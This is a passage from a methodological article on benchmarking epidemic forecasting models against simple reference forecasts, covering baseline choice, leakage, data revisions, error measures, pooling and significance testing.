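Lyu and colleagues also tried to improve the models by adding calendar information, removing zeros and outliers from the training target, and adding terms from standard epidemic equations. The best combination for each model and dataset lowered RMSE by 9% on average. This test was optimistic because it assumed that a forecaster would have chosen the right combination, yet many models still lost. The team also gave the problem to TusoAI, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites forecasting code and keeps the changes that help. Within 24 hours it produced a model that beat the last-value forecast on six of the 11 datasets. Much of the improvement remained when the team removed everything to do with neighbouring regions.

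Some of the last-value forecast's success comes from the study's design. A window of 100 weekly observations covers less than two years, and each network received only the latest 12 counts and no calendar information when making a forecast, so it could hardly learn a yearly cycle. However, doubling the window to 200 weeks made little difference, lowering the best RMSE on influenza-like illness from 0.824 to 0.811.

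Smoothing also helps the last-value forecast. Three of the nine daily datasets are seven-day averages, and a fourth uses another smoother. Seven-day averages from consecutive days share six of their seven values, so they would have a correlation of about 0.86 even if the daily counts were independent. The benchmark also uses finalised data, which leaves out the errors that late reports cause in the last-value forecast.

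The most useful result for choosing a reference comes from a supplementary check in which the team compared the last-value and seasonal naive forecasts. The table gives the RMSE for the three weekly datasets, with m = 52. The RSV data came from an extension to the main benchmark.

| Dataset | Years | Last-value | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive ÷ last-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | 2010–2019 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
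| Deaths from pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 | 2020–2025 | 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.88 |
| RSV hospitalisation rate | 2018–2025 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The influenza data end before the pandemic, so each winter was a good guide to the next. The death data begin with the pandemic, and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous year's values, had nearly twice the error of the other simple forecast. For RSV, the two forecasts had nearly equal errors.

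These differences can reverse a conclusion. A model with an RMSE of 0.95 on influenza-like illness would have had 12% less error than the last-value forecast but 16% more than the seasonal naive forecast. The best model in the training-window test, a neural network called STGCN, scored 0.82 on that dataset, the same as the seasonal naive forecast. If the two runs are comparable, STGCN did no better than copying last year's values, even with access to data from neighbouring states. On RSV, however, the TusoAI model without its spatial parts scored 0.69, about 30% lower than both simple forecasts.

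### The references used by the forecast hubs

Most published comparisons for COVID-19 and influenza come from forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams each week in a common format. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 of the hub's models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, using weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021.

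The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's reference, the COVIDhub-baseline, is a last-value forecast with a range around it. Cramer and colleagues describe it as a neutral model because its central forecast is for neither growth nor decline. To beat it, a team must predict the direction of the epidemic or judge the uncertainty better. A seasonal reference was impossible for about the first ten months of the evaluation because no state had a count from the same week a year earlier. When those counts became available, they came from the first wave of a new disease.

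*Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, uses the same reference and explains how to build its range. The forecaster collects all past week-to-week changes in the series, adds a copy of each change with the opposite sign, and takes quantiles of the combined set. The forecaster then adds these quantiles to the latest count to get the range, and raises any negative value to zero. Including the opposite signs makes the set symmetric around zero, so the median forecast equals the latest count. For longer horizons, the forecaster can add up one random draw from the set for each week ahead, which widens the range.

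In the invented series, the week-to-week changes over the same weeks of the last two years were +80, +90, +60, +60, +80 and +50. Adding the same changes with opposite signs gives a set from −90 to +90, so the range for the first week is 20 to 200 around a central forecast of 110. All six past changes were increases, but the reference is designed to ignore their direction. This makes it neutral, but also easy to beat for a disease that grows at the same time every year.

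CMU Delphi's *Introducing the flatline forecaster* shows how to produce last-value forecasts with prediction intervals for 56 US regions in a single command. The example's forecast date is 31 December 2021, but it uses the data as they stood on 31 May 2022. Anyone adapting it for an evaluation should use the version of the data available on the forecast date, or the last-value forecast will benefit from five months of corrections.

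*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* specified only a last-value forecast as a reference in advance. The organisers later added two more because they saw a need to compare against methods that were simple but not completely naive. One multiplied the latest count by the latest weekly growth factor, so weekly counts of 100 and 120 would give forecasts of 144 and then 173. The other was exponential smoothing without a seasonal component.

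The European hub reduced its dependence on one reference by comparing each model with all the others. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) scored its forecasts for 32 countries this way in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. They used the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the observed value.

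CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, uses the same last-value reference as the COVID-19 hub. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat this reference in 2021–22. A seasonal reference is also possible because influenza has decades of past seasons. The code in CDC's *Flusight-baseline* produces one alongside the standard version.

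### How much the choice changes the verdict

In *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, Mittermaier (2007) used hypothetical scenarios to show that a weather forecasting system can look better or worse depending on whether it is compared with a random forecast or the last observed value. Mittermaier judged the last value to be the stricter test.

Stapper and Funk (2025), in *Mind the Baseline*, compared ten types of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. With the same influenza forecasts, the share of models that beat the baseline varied between 10% and 93%, depending on the type of baseline. A claim that most models beat the baseline therefore reflects the choice of baseline at least as much as the quality of the models.

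Stapper and Funk also published software with ten reference models, probably the same ten as in the study. Their *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* documents nine of them, and the package index, *forecastbaselines*, adds STL.

| Reference model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Constant | The latest count at every horizon (the last-value forecast) |
| Marginal | The mean of recent counts, or of all past counts |
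| Kernel density | A smoothed distribution of past counts |
| Last similar dates | An average of counts from similar dates in earlier seasons |
| Least squares | A straight or curved trend line |
| Increase-decrease-stable | A forecast that depends on whether recent counts are rising, falling or stable |
| ARMA | A weighted combination of recent counts and recent errors, with an optional season |
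| INARCH | A forecast from recent values, designed for whole-number counts |
| Exponential smoothing | An average that favours recent counts, with optional trend and season |
| STL | A forecast from separate trend and seasonal parts |

The share of models that beat a simple forecast can vary widely with the choice of simple forecast. In midwinter, a model that forecasts one week ahead will easily beat the mean of all past counts, but it may lose to a forecast that repeats the latest count.

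Stapper and Funk drew up criteria for a suitable reference, and none of the ten references met all of them. They also found that a well-calibrated reference did not necessarily forecast well. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, its 90% ranges contain the true count 90% of the time. A range taken from all past weeks of the year can achieve this while being the same in July and January, so a hospital learns nothing from it about next week. A forecaster who chooses a reference for its calibration may therefore get one that almost any model can beat.

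The choice of reference also changed the ranking of the models. Averaging relative errors can cause this. Suppose that model A misses by 10 cases in one city and 40 in another, and that model B misses by 20 and 25. Against a reference that misses by 20 and 50, A's average relative error is 0.65 and B's is 0.75, so A leads. Against a reference that misses by 40 in both cities, the averages are 0.63 for A and 0.56 for B, so B leads. A geometric mean avoids this problem and puts A ahead both times, because the reference's errors cancel out of the comparison when both models have forecast every city.

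Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis can start from Stapper (2025), in *Baselines_Application_Data*, which contains the code and the data-processing scripts.

### A procedure for choosing

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, the 2020 guideline known as EPIFORGE, recommends comparing forecasts with a benchmark and justifying the choice (item 12). Suitable benchmarks include seasonal averages and a model that predicts from last week's count. If a published model clearly improves on such methods, it should be the comparator where possible.

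1. Count the complete seasons before the first test origin. With less than one, use the last-value forecast and perhaps a continued growth rate. With one, add the seasonal naive forecast. With two or more, add a seasonal average.
2. Set aside the test period. On the earlier data, calculate each reference's error separately for each horizon that the model will forecast.
3. For each horizon, name the reference with the lowest error on the earlier data as the main one. Write this down before anyone scores the model.
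4. Report the model's error against every reference in the set, at every horizon.

An abnormal year in the earlier data can distort the second step, and with fewer than about three seasons the result will be noisy even without one. The table gives a reasonable starting point for such cases.

| Situation | Reference likely to be hardest to beat |
|---|---|
| New disease with less than one season of data | Last-value, or continued growth early in a wave |
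| One or two weeks ahead | Last-value, or a seasonal curve adjusted to this year's level |
| Three to eight weeks ahead, regular season | Seasonal average, or a seasonal curve adjusted to this year's level |
| Several months ahead, regular season | Seasonal average |
| Several months ahead, no regular season | Mean or median of all past weeks |
| No cases in most weeks | Zero |

Under the same simple model as before, a long-horizon forecast of the overall mean has an error variance of σ² plus the variance of the seasonal curve, while the seasonal naive forecast has an error variance of 2σ². The seasonal naive forecast therefore beats the overall mean only if the season is regular enough for the seasonal curve to have a larger variance than the year-to-year noise. An average of the same week over n years beats the overall mean once the seasonal variance exceeds σ²/n, so it can help for a weakly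 seasonal disease where the seasonal naive forecast does not. For a disease with no season, the overall mean beats the last-value forecast once ρ^h falls below one half, which happens at a horizon of about seven weeks when ρ is 0.9.

Rare diseases need different benchmarks because the case count is often zero. Keyel and Kilpatrick, in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten simple forecasts of human West Nile virus cases. The strongest included one that always predicted zero cases, one based on earlier cases, and one based on a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts with many zeros and a few large outbreaks. They note that many studies compare their model only with the overall mean, using R², which they consider insufficient.

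One objection to using several reference forecasts is that an author can run six and publish only the one that the model beats. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) lists small sets of comparison models, often with inconsistent and unfair tuning, among the common faults of forecasting studies. In an idealised case where a model and four references are equally accurate, and each is equally likely to come last in a test, the model has an 80% chance of beating at least one reference. With a single reference, the chance would be 50%.

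Demanding that the model beat all four is too strict, since an equally good model would do so only 20% of the time and a modestly better one would often fail too. This is why the third step fixes the main reference in advance, using earlier data. Researchers who think of another reference later can state which ones they had planned and which they added, as the German and Polish organisers did.

Limiting each paper to one reference forecast would not remove the opportunity to pick a favorable one either. The share of models that beat the reference ranges from 10% to 93% depending on which reference is used, so an author who is free to choose it can largely determine the verdict, and readers would have no other comparison in the table to check it against.

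## Running and scoring the comparison

In a fair comparison, the model and the seasonal naive forecast cover the same places and target weeks and have access to the same information on each forecast date. Mistakes in the set-up usually favour the model, because future data leaked into its training can improve its forecasts, while the seasonal naive forecast involves no training.

### Moving the forecast origin through whole seasons

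The quickest test is to hold back the last few weeks of data and forecast them once. Each place then has only one forecast per horizon, and the result depends on whether those weeks fell in a quiet autumn or at a peak. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of methods and common mistakes, describes rolling-origin evaluation as usually more practical. The forecaster moves the origin forward one step, adds the new count, forecasts again, and repeats until the end of the test period.

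Suppose a health department has 12 seasons of weekly counts for ten regions. It could use the first seven seasons to train the model, the next two to choose the model's settings, and the last three for the test. If the model forecasts one to four weeks ahead from each of the 156 test weeks, the test contains 156 × 4 × 10 = 6,240 forecasts. The test should cover whole seasons because counts mostly rise from October to January, so a test limited to those months favours any model that tends to forecast growth.

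The forecaster can retrain the model at every origin, or retrain it occasionally and feed it new counts in between. Either is fair if the department would do the same in practice. The training period can grow as the origin moves (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest weeks (a rolling window). A rolling window helps when old data no longer resemble new data, but it must cover several seasons for the model to learn the yearly cycle. With either window, the model may learn from a past example only after that example's target week has ended. At week 100, for instance, the latest example a model for horizon 4 can learn from pairs inputs up to week 96 with the count in week 100.

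Random splits break this rule. *Predicting virologically confirmed influenza using school absences in Allegheny County* tests its models in several ways, including one that trains on a random 80% of weeks. If the third week of January is in the test set and the weeks on either side are in the training data, a flexible model can do well by interpolating. The researchers also left out one whole influenza season at a time, which prevents this interpolation. But the models in that test still train on seasons after the one they predict, so it is better for studying which variables are informative than for supporting claims about forecasting.

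The model and the reference must be scored on exactly the same forecast targets. The comparison also needs separate results for each horizon, because the seasonal naive forecast for a given target week is the same at every horizon up to a year, while most models improve as the target week gets closer. A model can therefore have a relative error of 0.5 one week ahead and 1.1 eight weeks ahead, and averaging the two would hide that it does worse than the reference at eight weeks.

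### Using the data as they stood at each origin

Agencies revise their counts, so the figure for a single week can have many versions. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that stores, with every observation, the date of the events and the date the database issued the figure. A forecaster can then reconstruct the data available on a given day. At each forecast origin, the model's training data and inputs should come from the version available on that date. Every method should be scored against the same later version.

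Revisions can change first estimates of influenza-like illness in the United States by up to 25% in either direction and can continue for 40 weeks, according to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains that early versions of these data tend to be too low at the start of a season and too high towards its end. Forecasts that use these early data uncorrected may therefore predict a peak that is too low and too late, and later overestimate how long the epidemic will last.

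In the invented series, suppose the trained model's forecasts are proportional to the latest count, which the agency first reported as 90 and later corrected to 110. On final data, the model's relative error against the seasonal naive forecast is 0.58, as before. With the first-reported count, each of the model's forecasts shrinks by 18%, while the seasonal naive forecast does not change. The model's MAE rises from 36.25 to 80.6, and its relative error becomes 1.29. A test on final data would therefore show the model clearly outperforming the seasonal naive forecast, even though it would have been less accurate in use.

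McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, measured this effect by forecasting COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. They started with a simple model of recent case rates and added one extra signal at a time, such as the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms. Scores looked as much as 10% better when they used final data instead of the data available at the time. The ranking also changed. A signal from one set of insurance claims clearly improved the simple model on final data, but added almost nothing on the data available at the time, because late claims kept changing its latest values.

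Researchers also have to decide which weeks are too unreliable to score. Cramer and colleagues left out observations first published in the two weeks before they downloaded their scoring data, and the 11 cases in which a state's corrections produced a negative number of deaths. When a later release changed a data point by more than 5%, Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts made in the week of that data point and the week after. Such rules affect the comparison. In the US hub, the last-value reference tended to make its largest errors when a state had just reported a backlog of deaths, while most models still performed well, so removing those weeks makes the last-value forecast look better than it was.

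Some agencies keep no old versions of their data. Researchers can then use final data if they say so. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, for example, uses final data and describes its set-up as idealised. Researchers can also withhold the latest one or two weeks of data from every method, which crudely imitates late reporting. In *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) offer a third option, a method that predicts the final value of a recent count from the way earlier counts changed. A forecaster who uses such a correction should treat it as part of the model and test it on old versions of the data.

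Future data can also leak in through data preparation. A centred seven-week average at the forecast origin includes three future weeks. Dividing a whole series by its maximum gives the model information about the size of the largest epidemic, even if that epidemic is in the test period. Smoothing and scaling therefore have to be redone at every origin, using only past data.

### Tuning and the choice of test cases

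Developers choose a machine-learning model's settings, such as the depth of its trees or the length of its input window, by trying alternatives. If they pick the version with the lowest test error, the published error will be too low. Suppose 20 versions of a model are all exactly as accurate as the seasonal naive forecast, and their measured relative errors vary independently by chance around 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 would have an expected relative error of about 0.91, so a model with no advantage would appear to beat the seasonal naive forecast by 9%.

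Developers avoid tuning a model on its test data by choosing settings on the seasons between the training and test periods, then running the test once. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a proposal for judging forecasts for small farms, illustrates what can go wrong otherwise. A group trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025, which it describes as a held-out test. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, and they turn out much worse in use. The proposal therefore calls for developers to disclose any model selection or fine-tuning on the test data.

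The reference models should be tuned as carefully as the machine-learning model. A seasonal average depends on how many years it includes, and exponential smoothing has several options. If a developer tries 200 versions of a neural network but runs exponential smoothing once on its default settings, part of the gap in their scores reflects the difference in tuning effort.

The choice of datasets can matter as much as the choice of settings. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then looked for small groups of datasets on which each method would rank well. By choosing four datasets, the number most studies report, a researcher could have made six of the 13 methods come first and ten finish in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. In disease forecasting, researchers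 make the same kind of choice when they decide which diseases, regions and years to include. A study of influenza in four states needs a reason for using those four, and researchers should settle on that reason before they see the results.

Researchers can also bias a test by choosing which weeks to score based on what happened in them. Suppose a week has 100 cases three times in four and 300 cases one time in four, and no data available beforehand can distinguish the two. A constant forecast of 100 has an MAE of 50, and a constant forecast of 300 has an MAE of 150. If the researcher scores only the outbreak weeks, the forecast of 300 has no error and the better forecast misses by 200 every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in shops that check their forecasts only on the best-selling and worst-selling products. Cramer and colleagues similarly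 warn that scoring only the turning points of an epidemic may reward models that often predict extreme changes. Researchers can safely divide the weeks by information available when the forecast was made, such as the calendar month or whether recent counts were rising.

### Average errors

For n forecasts ŷᵢ of observed counts yᵢ, the two usual averages are:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

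RMSE squares the errors, so it gives large misses more weight than MAE does. A model that misses by 20 cases in each of four weeks has an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of 20. A model that is exactly right in three weeks and misses by 60 in the fourth has a lower MAE (15) but a higher RMSE (30). If one badly missed peak would harm a hospital more than many small errors, RMSE is the better measure. MAE is less sensitive to a single odd week, such as one with a reporting backlog.

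The best forecast also depends on the measure. The median of the possible counts minimises the expected MAE, and the mean minimises the expected RMSE. With rare diseases, the median and mean can differ enough to change which forecast scores better. If a district records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 cases in five weeks, a constant forecast of 0 has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 4.5. A constant forecast of 2, the mean, has an MAE of 3.2 and an RMSE of 4. Using MAE alone, a researcher could therefore conclude that a model which never predicts a case is the best available. A model trained to minimise squared errors may also score worse on MAE only because of this mismatch, so it helps to choose the measure before training.

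Percentage errors are a poor choice for scoring forecasts of seasonal diseases. Forecasting 4 cases when 2 occur gives the same percentage error as forecasting 800 when 400 occur, so summer weeks with few cases can dominate the average. In a week with no cases, the percentage error is undefined.

### Dividing by the reference's error

To calculate a relative error or a skill score (one minus the relative error), the forecaster should average the errors before dividing. Suppose a model misses by 10 cases in each of three weeks and the seasonal naive forecast misses by 1, 30 and 29. The ratio of the averages is 10/20 = 0.5. The average of the three weekly ratios is about 3.6, because last year's count was nearly right in the first week, making that week's ratio 10. If last year's count had been exactly right, that ratio would have been undefined.

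The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes its divisor from the training period instead:

MASE = MAE of the model in the test period ÷ [(1/(T − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)|]

The sum runs over training weeks m + 1 to T, where m is the seasonal period and T is the last training week. This divisor is stable and does not depend on the test data. The two invented cases in the table show how much a difference between the training and test years can distort the result.

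| | Quiet test years | Disrupted test years |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive error in training | 100 | 100 |
| Model error in the test | 40 | 150 |
| Seasonal naive error in the test | 30 | 300 |
| MASE | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Relative error | 1.33 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the training years included some irregular epidemics and the test years were calm. The model's error was a third higher than that of the reference, the seasonal naive forecast, even though its MASE of 0.40 looks like a large improvement. In the second case, the disease behaved very differently after training ended. The model halved the reference's error, but its MASE of 1.50 looks like failure. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* includes an example like the second case, in which a sudden shift at the forecast origin pushes a model's MASE above 1 while the reference does even worse in the test.

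Readers can avoid this mistake if the study also reports the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE over the same test weeks. In the first case that MASE is 0.30, so the relative error is 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33. Readers should also check m. With m = 1 and weekly data, the divisor is the average change from one week to the next, which is often so small that a good forecast for eight weeks ahead can have a MASE far above 1. MASE values from studies with different divisors are not comparable.

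### Scoring ranges

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the width of a forecast's prediction intervals and how far observed counts fall outside them into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) described its use for epidemics in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* because the COVID-19 hubs collected forecasts as intervals, whereas the logarithmic score, common in earlier disease challenges, needs a full probability distribution.

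The score starts with a single range from l to u that should contain the count y with probability 1 − α. An 80% range has α = 0.2. Its interval score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range, if y falls outside)

For an 80% range, each case outside the range costs as much as ten cases of width. For a 95% range, it costs as much as 40. The WIS then combines K ranges with the median forecast q:

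WIS = [½ |y − q| + Σ (α/2) × IS] ÷ (K + ½)

The WIS extends MAE to forecasts with uncertainty, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast has only a median. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains that the score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

The table applies the formula to the invented series, with one 80% range per forecast. The seasonal naive ranges come from the earlier calculation with absolute differences. The trained model has better central forecasts, but its developer set a range of only 10 cases on either side of each one.

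| Weeks after the origin | Observed | Seasonal naive (range) | WIS | Trained model (range) | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 120 (90–160) | 14.7 | 140 (130–150) | 4.7 |
| 2 | 230 | 180 (135–240) | 23.7 | 205 (195–215) | 19.7 |
| 3 | 340 | 260 (195–347) | 36.8 | 290 (280–300) | 44.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 310 (233–413) | 42.0 | 340 (330–350) | 54.7 |
| Average | | | 29.3 | | 30.9 |

The model's relative WIS is 30.9 ÷ 29.3 = 1.06, although its relative MAE is 0.58. A department that used only the central forecast would prefer the model, but one that planned spare beds from the top of the model's range would have had too few in three of the four weeks, with 50 more cases than planned for in the last.

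Coverage, the share of observations that fall inside the ranges, is easier to explain to officials but should not decide the comparison. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session of an online course, notes that a forecaster can reach perfect 90% coverage by making nine of every ten ranges infinitely wide and the tenth infinitely narrow. It uses the US hub's forecasts of weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions from November 2024 to July 2025. One of the hub's reference models, a seasonal average built from data since 2022, had 50% ranges that contained 49% of the observations and 90% ranges that contained 93%, yet its relative WIS was more than twice that of the last-value reference.

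### Scoring on the log scale

Errors in counts grow with the size of the epidemic, so the peak weeks and the largest places can dominate any average. One remedy is to replace each forecast and observation with log(1 + count) before scoring. In the invented series, the seasonal naive forecast's errors over the four weeks are 30, 50, 80 and 90 cases. On the log scale they are 0.22, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.25, nearly equal because the forecast was too low by a similar proportion each week.

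Scoring forecasts on the log scale also measures how well they capture growth. Forecast and actual growth are both measured from the latest count at the forecast origin, so the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the observation equals the difference between forecast and actual growth. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* applied this method to the European hub's forecasts, which noticeably changed the ranking of the models. The original scale penalized overshooting a peak more than missing the start of the next rise, while the log scale penalized the two mistakes about equally.

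The choice of scale can reverse how a model ranks against a reference. In the NFIDD data, where the average model has a relative WIS of 1, the CMU-TimeSeries model scored 1.04 on the original scale, slightly worse than the last-value reference's 0.97. On the log scale, the model scored 0.82 and the reference 1.08. Hospital bed planners need errors measured in cases, since a 10% error matters more in a large outbreak. The log scale makes more sense for detecting growth early in both small and large places. If a study reports both, readers can see whether a model's advantage depends on the scale.

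### When some forecasts are missing

When comparing one model with one reference, a researcher can easily handle missing forecasts by scoring only the weeks that both cover. Skipping this step can make a worse model look better. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast misses by 10 cases in each of two quiet weeks and by 50 in each of two winter weeks, an average of 30. A model that covers only the quiet weeks and misses by 12 in each has 40% of the reference's average error, but 120% of it on the weeks they share.

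Teams in a forecast hub join late, take holidays, or decline to submit when they distrust their model's output, so missing forecasts often coincide with difficult weeks. In the NFIDD data, one model scored about 2% worse than the last-value reference after an adjustment for the difficulty of the forecasts it made, even though its average WIS was 12.0 against the reference's 59.7. It had covered only two of the four horizons, 18 of the 33 weeks and no national totals.

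With many models and different gaps, the usual adjustment compares the models in pairs. For models i and j, the researcher takes only the cases that both forecast and calculates:

θᵢⱼ = average WIS of model i ÷ average WIS of model j

Model i's overall score θᵢ is the geometric mean of its ratios against every model. Dividing θᵢ by the reference model's θ gives a relative WIS, so the reference scores 1. The same procedure works for MAE. The result depends on which models took part, and it becomes unreliable when two models share few forecast targets. As a rule of thumb, the NFIDD course suggests that every pair should share at least half of their targets. Cramer and colleagues included only models with complete submissions in at least 60% of the weeks, and the ranking held when they varied this threshold.

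### How pooling hides losses

When a single relative error is calculated across many places, one place can determine almost all of it. In the invented example below, one region is about a hundred times the size of the other nine.

| | Seasonal naive error | Model error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large region | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Each of nine small regions | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| All ten, pooled | 1,090 | 1,008 | 0.92 |

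The pooled figure shows an 8% improvement, but nine of the ten regional health departments would have done better by copying last year's counts. The geometric mean of the ten relative errors, which reflects the typical region, is 1.17. Both figures are valid, and a national agency that buys antiviral drugs for the whole country may prefer the pooled one because it cares about total cases. A study that offers its model to districts should report in how many districts the model beat the seasonal naive forecast. One weakness of the geometric mean is that a near-perfect result in one tiny region can pull it down.

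The national total is often the largest series in the data, so including it can change how models rank. In the NFIDD comparison, the model NEU_ISI-AdaptiveEnsemble had a relative WIS of 0.90 with the national series included, and the last-value reference had 0.97. Without the national series, the model scored 1.05 and the reference 0.94. Cramer and colleagues left the national series out of their averages for this reason. They also left out the territories, where many models correctly predicted few or no deaths, because these easy cases would have improved the models' scores.

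Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that 11 models beat the last-value reference on national case counts, but only seven of 22 did so for states and territories. Only two matched or beat it in every state and territory, and both combined several other models. Most models had less advantage over the reference in small counties than in large ones. A good national result is therefore weak evidence that a model will beat the reference in a small district.

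Pooling over horizons and seasons causes the same problem. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts, 11 models had a lower average WIS than the reference one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The reference's average WIS was 35.8 at one week and 70.1 at four, so longer horizons had more weight in any pooled average. A severe winter also dominates a pooled MAE, which is a good reason to publish one relative error per season.

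### How much evidence the test contains

The department's 6,240 test forecasts cover only three epidemics, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. If the model underestimates an epidemic this week, it will probably also do so next week and in the neighbouring region. Lopez and colleagues found that a leading model's relative WIS was similar in nearby states, with a spatial correlation (Moran's I) of 0.36.

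Simple formulas give the amount of information lost to such correlations. If the difference in error between the model and the reference has a correlation of 0.8 from one week to the next, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, then 156 weeks contain about as much information on the average difference as 17 independent weeks. If the differences in any two of 50 states have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 states contain about as much information as three independent ones.

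The Diebold–Mariano test is the standard way to allow for correlation over time. For each week t, let d(t) be the model's absolute error minus the reference's. The WIS or squared errors would also work. The test statistic is:

DM = d̄ ÷ √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here d̄ is the average of the n differences, γ₀ is their variance, γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart, and h is the horizon. Under the usual normal approximation, a value below −1.96 is significant evidence at the 5% level that the model has the lower error. With several places, the researcher should average the differences across places within each week and then test the resulting weekly series, because treating every place as a separate sample would overstate the evidence.

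Suppose the model's error is 8 cases lower on average over the 156 weeks, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 40. If the researcher ignores the correlation between weeks, the statistic is −2.5 and the improvement appears significant. With a weekly correlation of 0.8 and a four-week horizon, the formula includes three covariances and gives −1.1. Including the correlation at all longer gaps would give −0.8. The cut-off at h − 1 is right for ideal forecasts, whose errors are uncorrelated at gaps of h weeks or more, but if a model underestimates a whole epidemic, its errors stay correlated for months.

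The test also tends to find too many significant differences in short samples because V is itself an uncertain estimate. A corrected version, known as fixed-smoothing, compares the statistic with a wider distribution than the normal one. *ForeComp* (2026), which presents a software package for such tests, repeated an earlier comparison of professional economic forecasts with a simple benchmark. In some cases only the ordinary test found a significant difference, which fits its tendency to find too many.

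The test can also miss a real difference. It has little power when the difference occurs during a short disruption, even if the difference is very large. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) found this for economic forecasts around COVID-19. A plot of the weekly differences would show such an episode. Testing many places and horizons separately can instead produce false positives. If the model were no different from the reference, about two of 40 tests (ten regions at four horizons) would reach the 5% level by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

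A block bootstrap avoids the normal approximation. The researcher divides the test period into blocks of consecutive weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until the sample is as long as the original, and recalculates the relative error. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives a range. Each draw should use the same weeks for all regions and both methods, to preserve the correlation between regions. The blocks must also be longer than the period over which weeks are correlated. Even then, a bootstrap with 13 blocks of 12 weeks would treat parts of the same three epidemics as separate evidence, and the range would probably be too narrow.

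Drawing whole seasons is the more honest choice, but it shows how little three seasons can prove.

| Season | Model MAE | Seasonal naive MAE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | 1.10 |
| All three | 54 | 63 | 0.86 |

Three seasons can be drawn with replacement in only 27 equally likely ways. The chance of drawing the third season all three times is 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the 95% range leaves out at each end, and the same is true of the second season. The range therefore runs from the best season to the worst, 0.75 to 1.10, which the table already shows. Even a few more seasons help. If the model and the reference were equally likely to win any season, independently of the others, the model would win three out of three 12.5% of the time and five out of five about 3% of the time.

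No resampling method can account for a kind of season that is missing from the data. Extending the test further back adds seasons, but models have less earlier data to train on for those seasons, and the data may come from a different surveillance system. McDonald and colleagues avoided formal claims of significance and checked whether their conclusions held under many different analyses. With three or four seasons, that check and a table of results by season are often more informative than a p-value.

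### What a report must state

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* sets the useful standard that a reviewer should be able to replicate an evaluation from its description. For a disease model, the description needs the following details.

| The report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| First and last forecast origin, the spacing between origins, and the number of whole seasons | One unusual season may explain the result |
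| The seasonal period m and the rule for matching weeks | With m = 7 or m = 1, the "seasonal naive forecast" contains no yearly pattern |
| The data version behind the training, the inputs and the scores | Final data can favour models that use recent weeks |
| The seasons behind each choice of settings, and the number of versions tried, for the model and the references | The best of many versions looks better than it is |
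| Every rule for leaving out places, weeks or forecasts, and the number left out | Exclusions can remove the cases in which one method fails |
| The errors of the model and the reference in cases, beside their ratio | A reader can recalculate the ratio and see whether the errors matter in practice |
| Results by horizon, season and place, with the number of places in which the model won | A pooled figure can hide losses |
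| The method behind any uncertainty range, and whether it resamples weeks, blocks or seasons | A range that treats weeks as independent is too narrow |

The most useful addition is a file with every forecast, its origin, target week and observed count, so that readers can repeat the scoring with another reference forecast, another measure or a different set of places. Cramer and colleagues published both the forecasts and the code for their evaluation.

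## Results for models trained on a disease's own history

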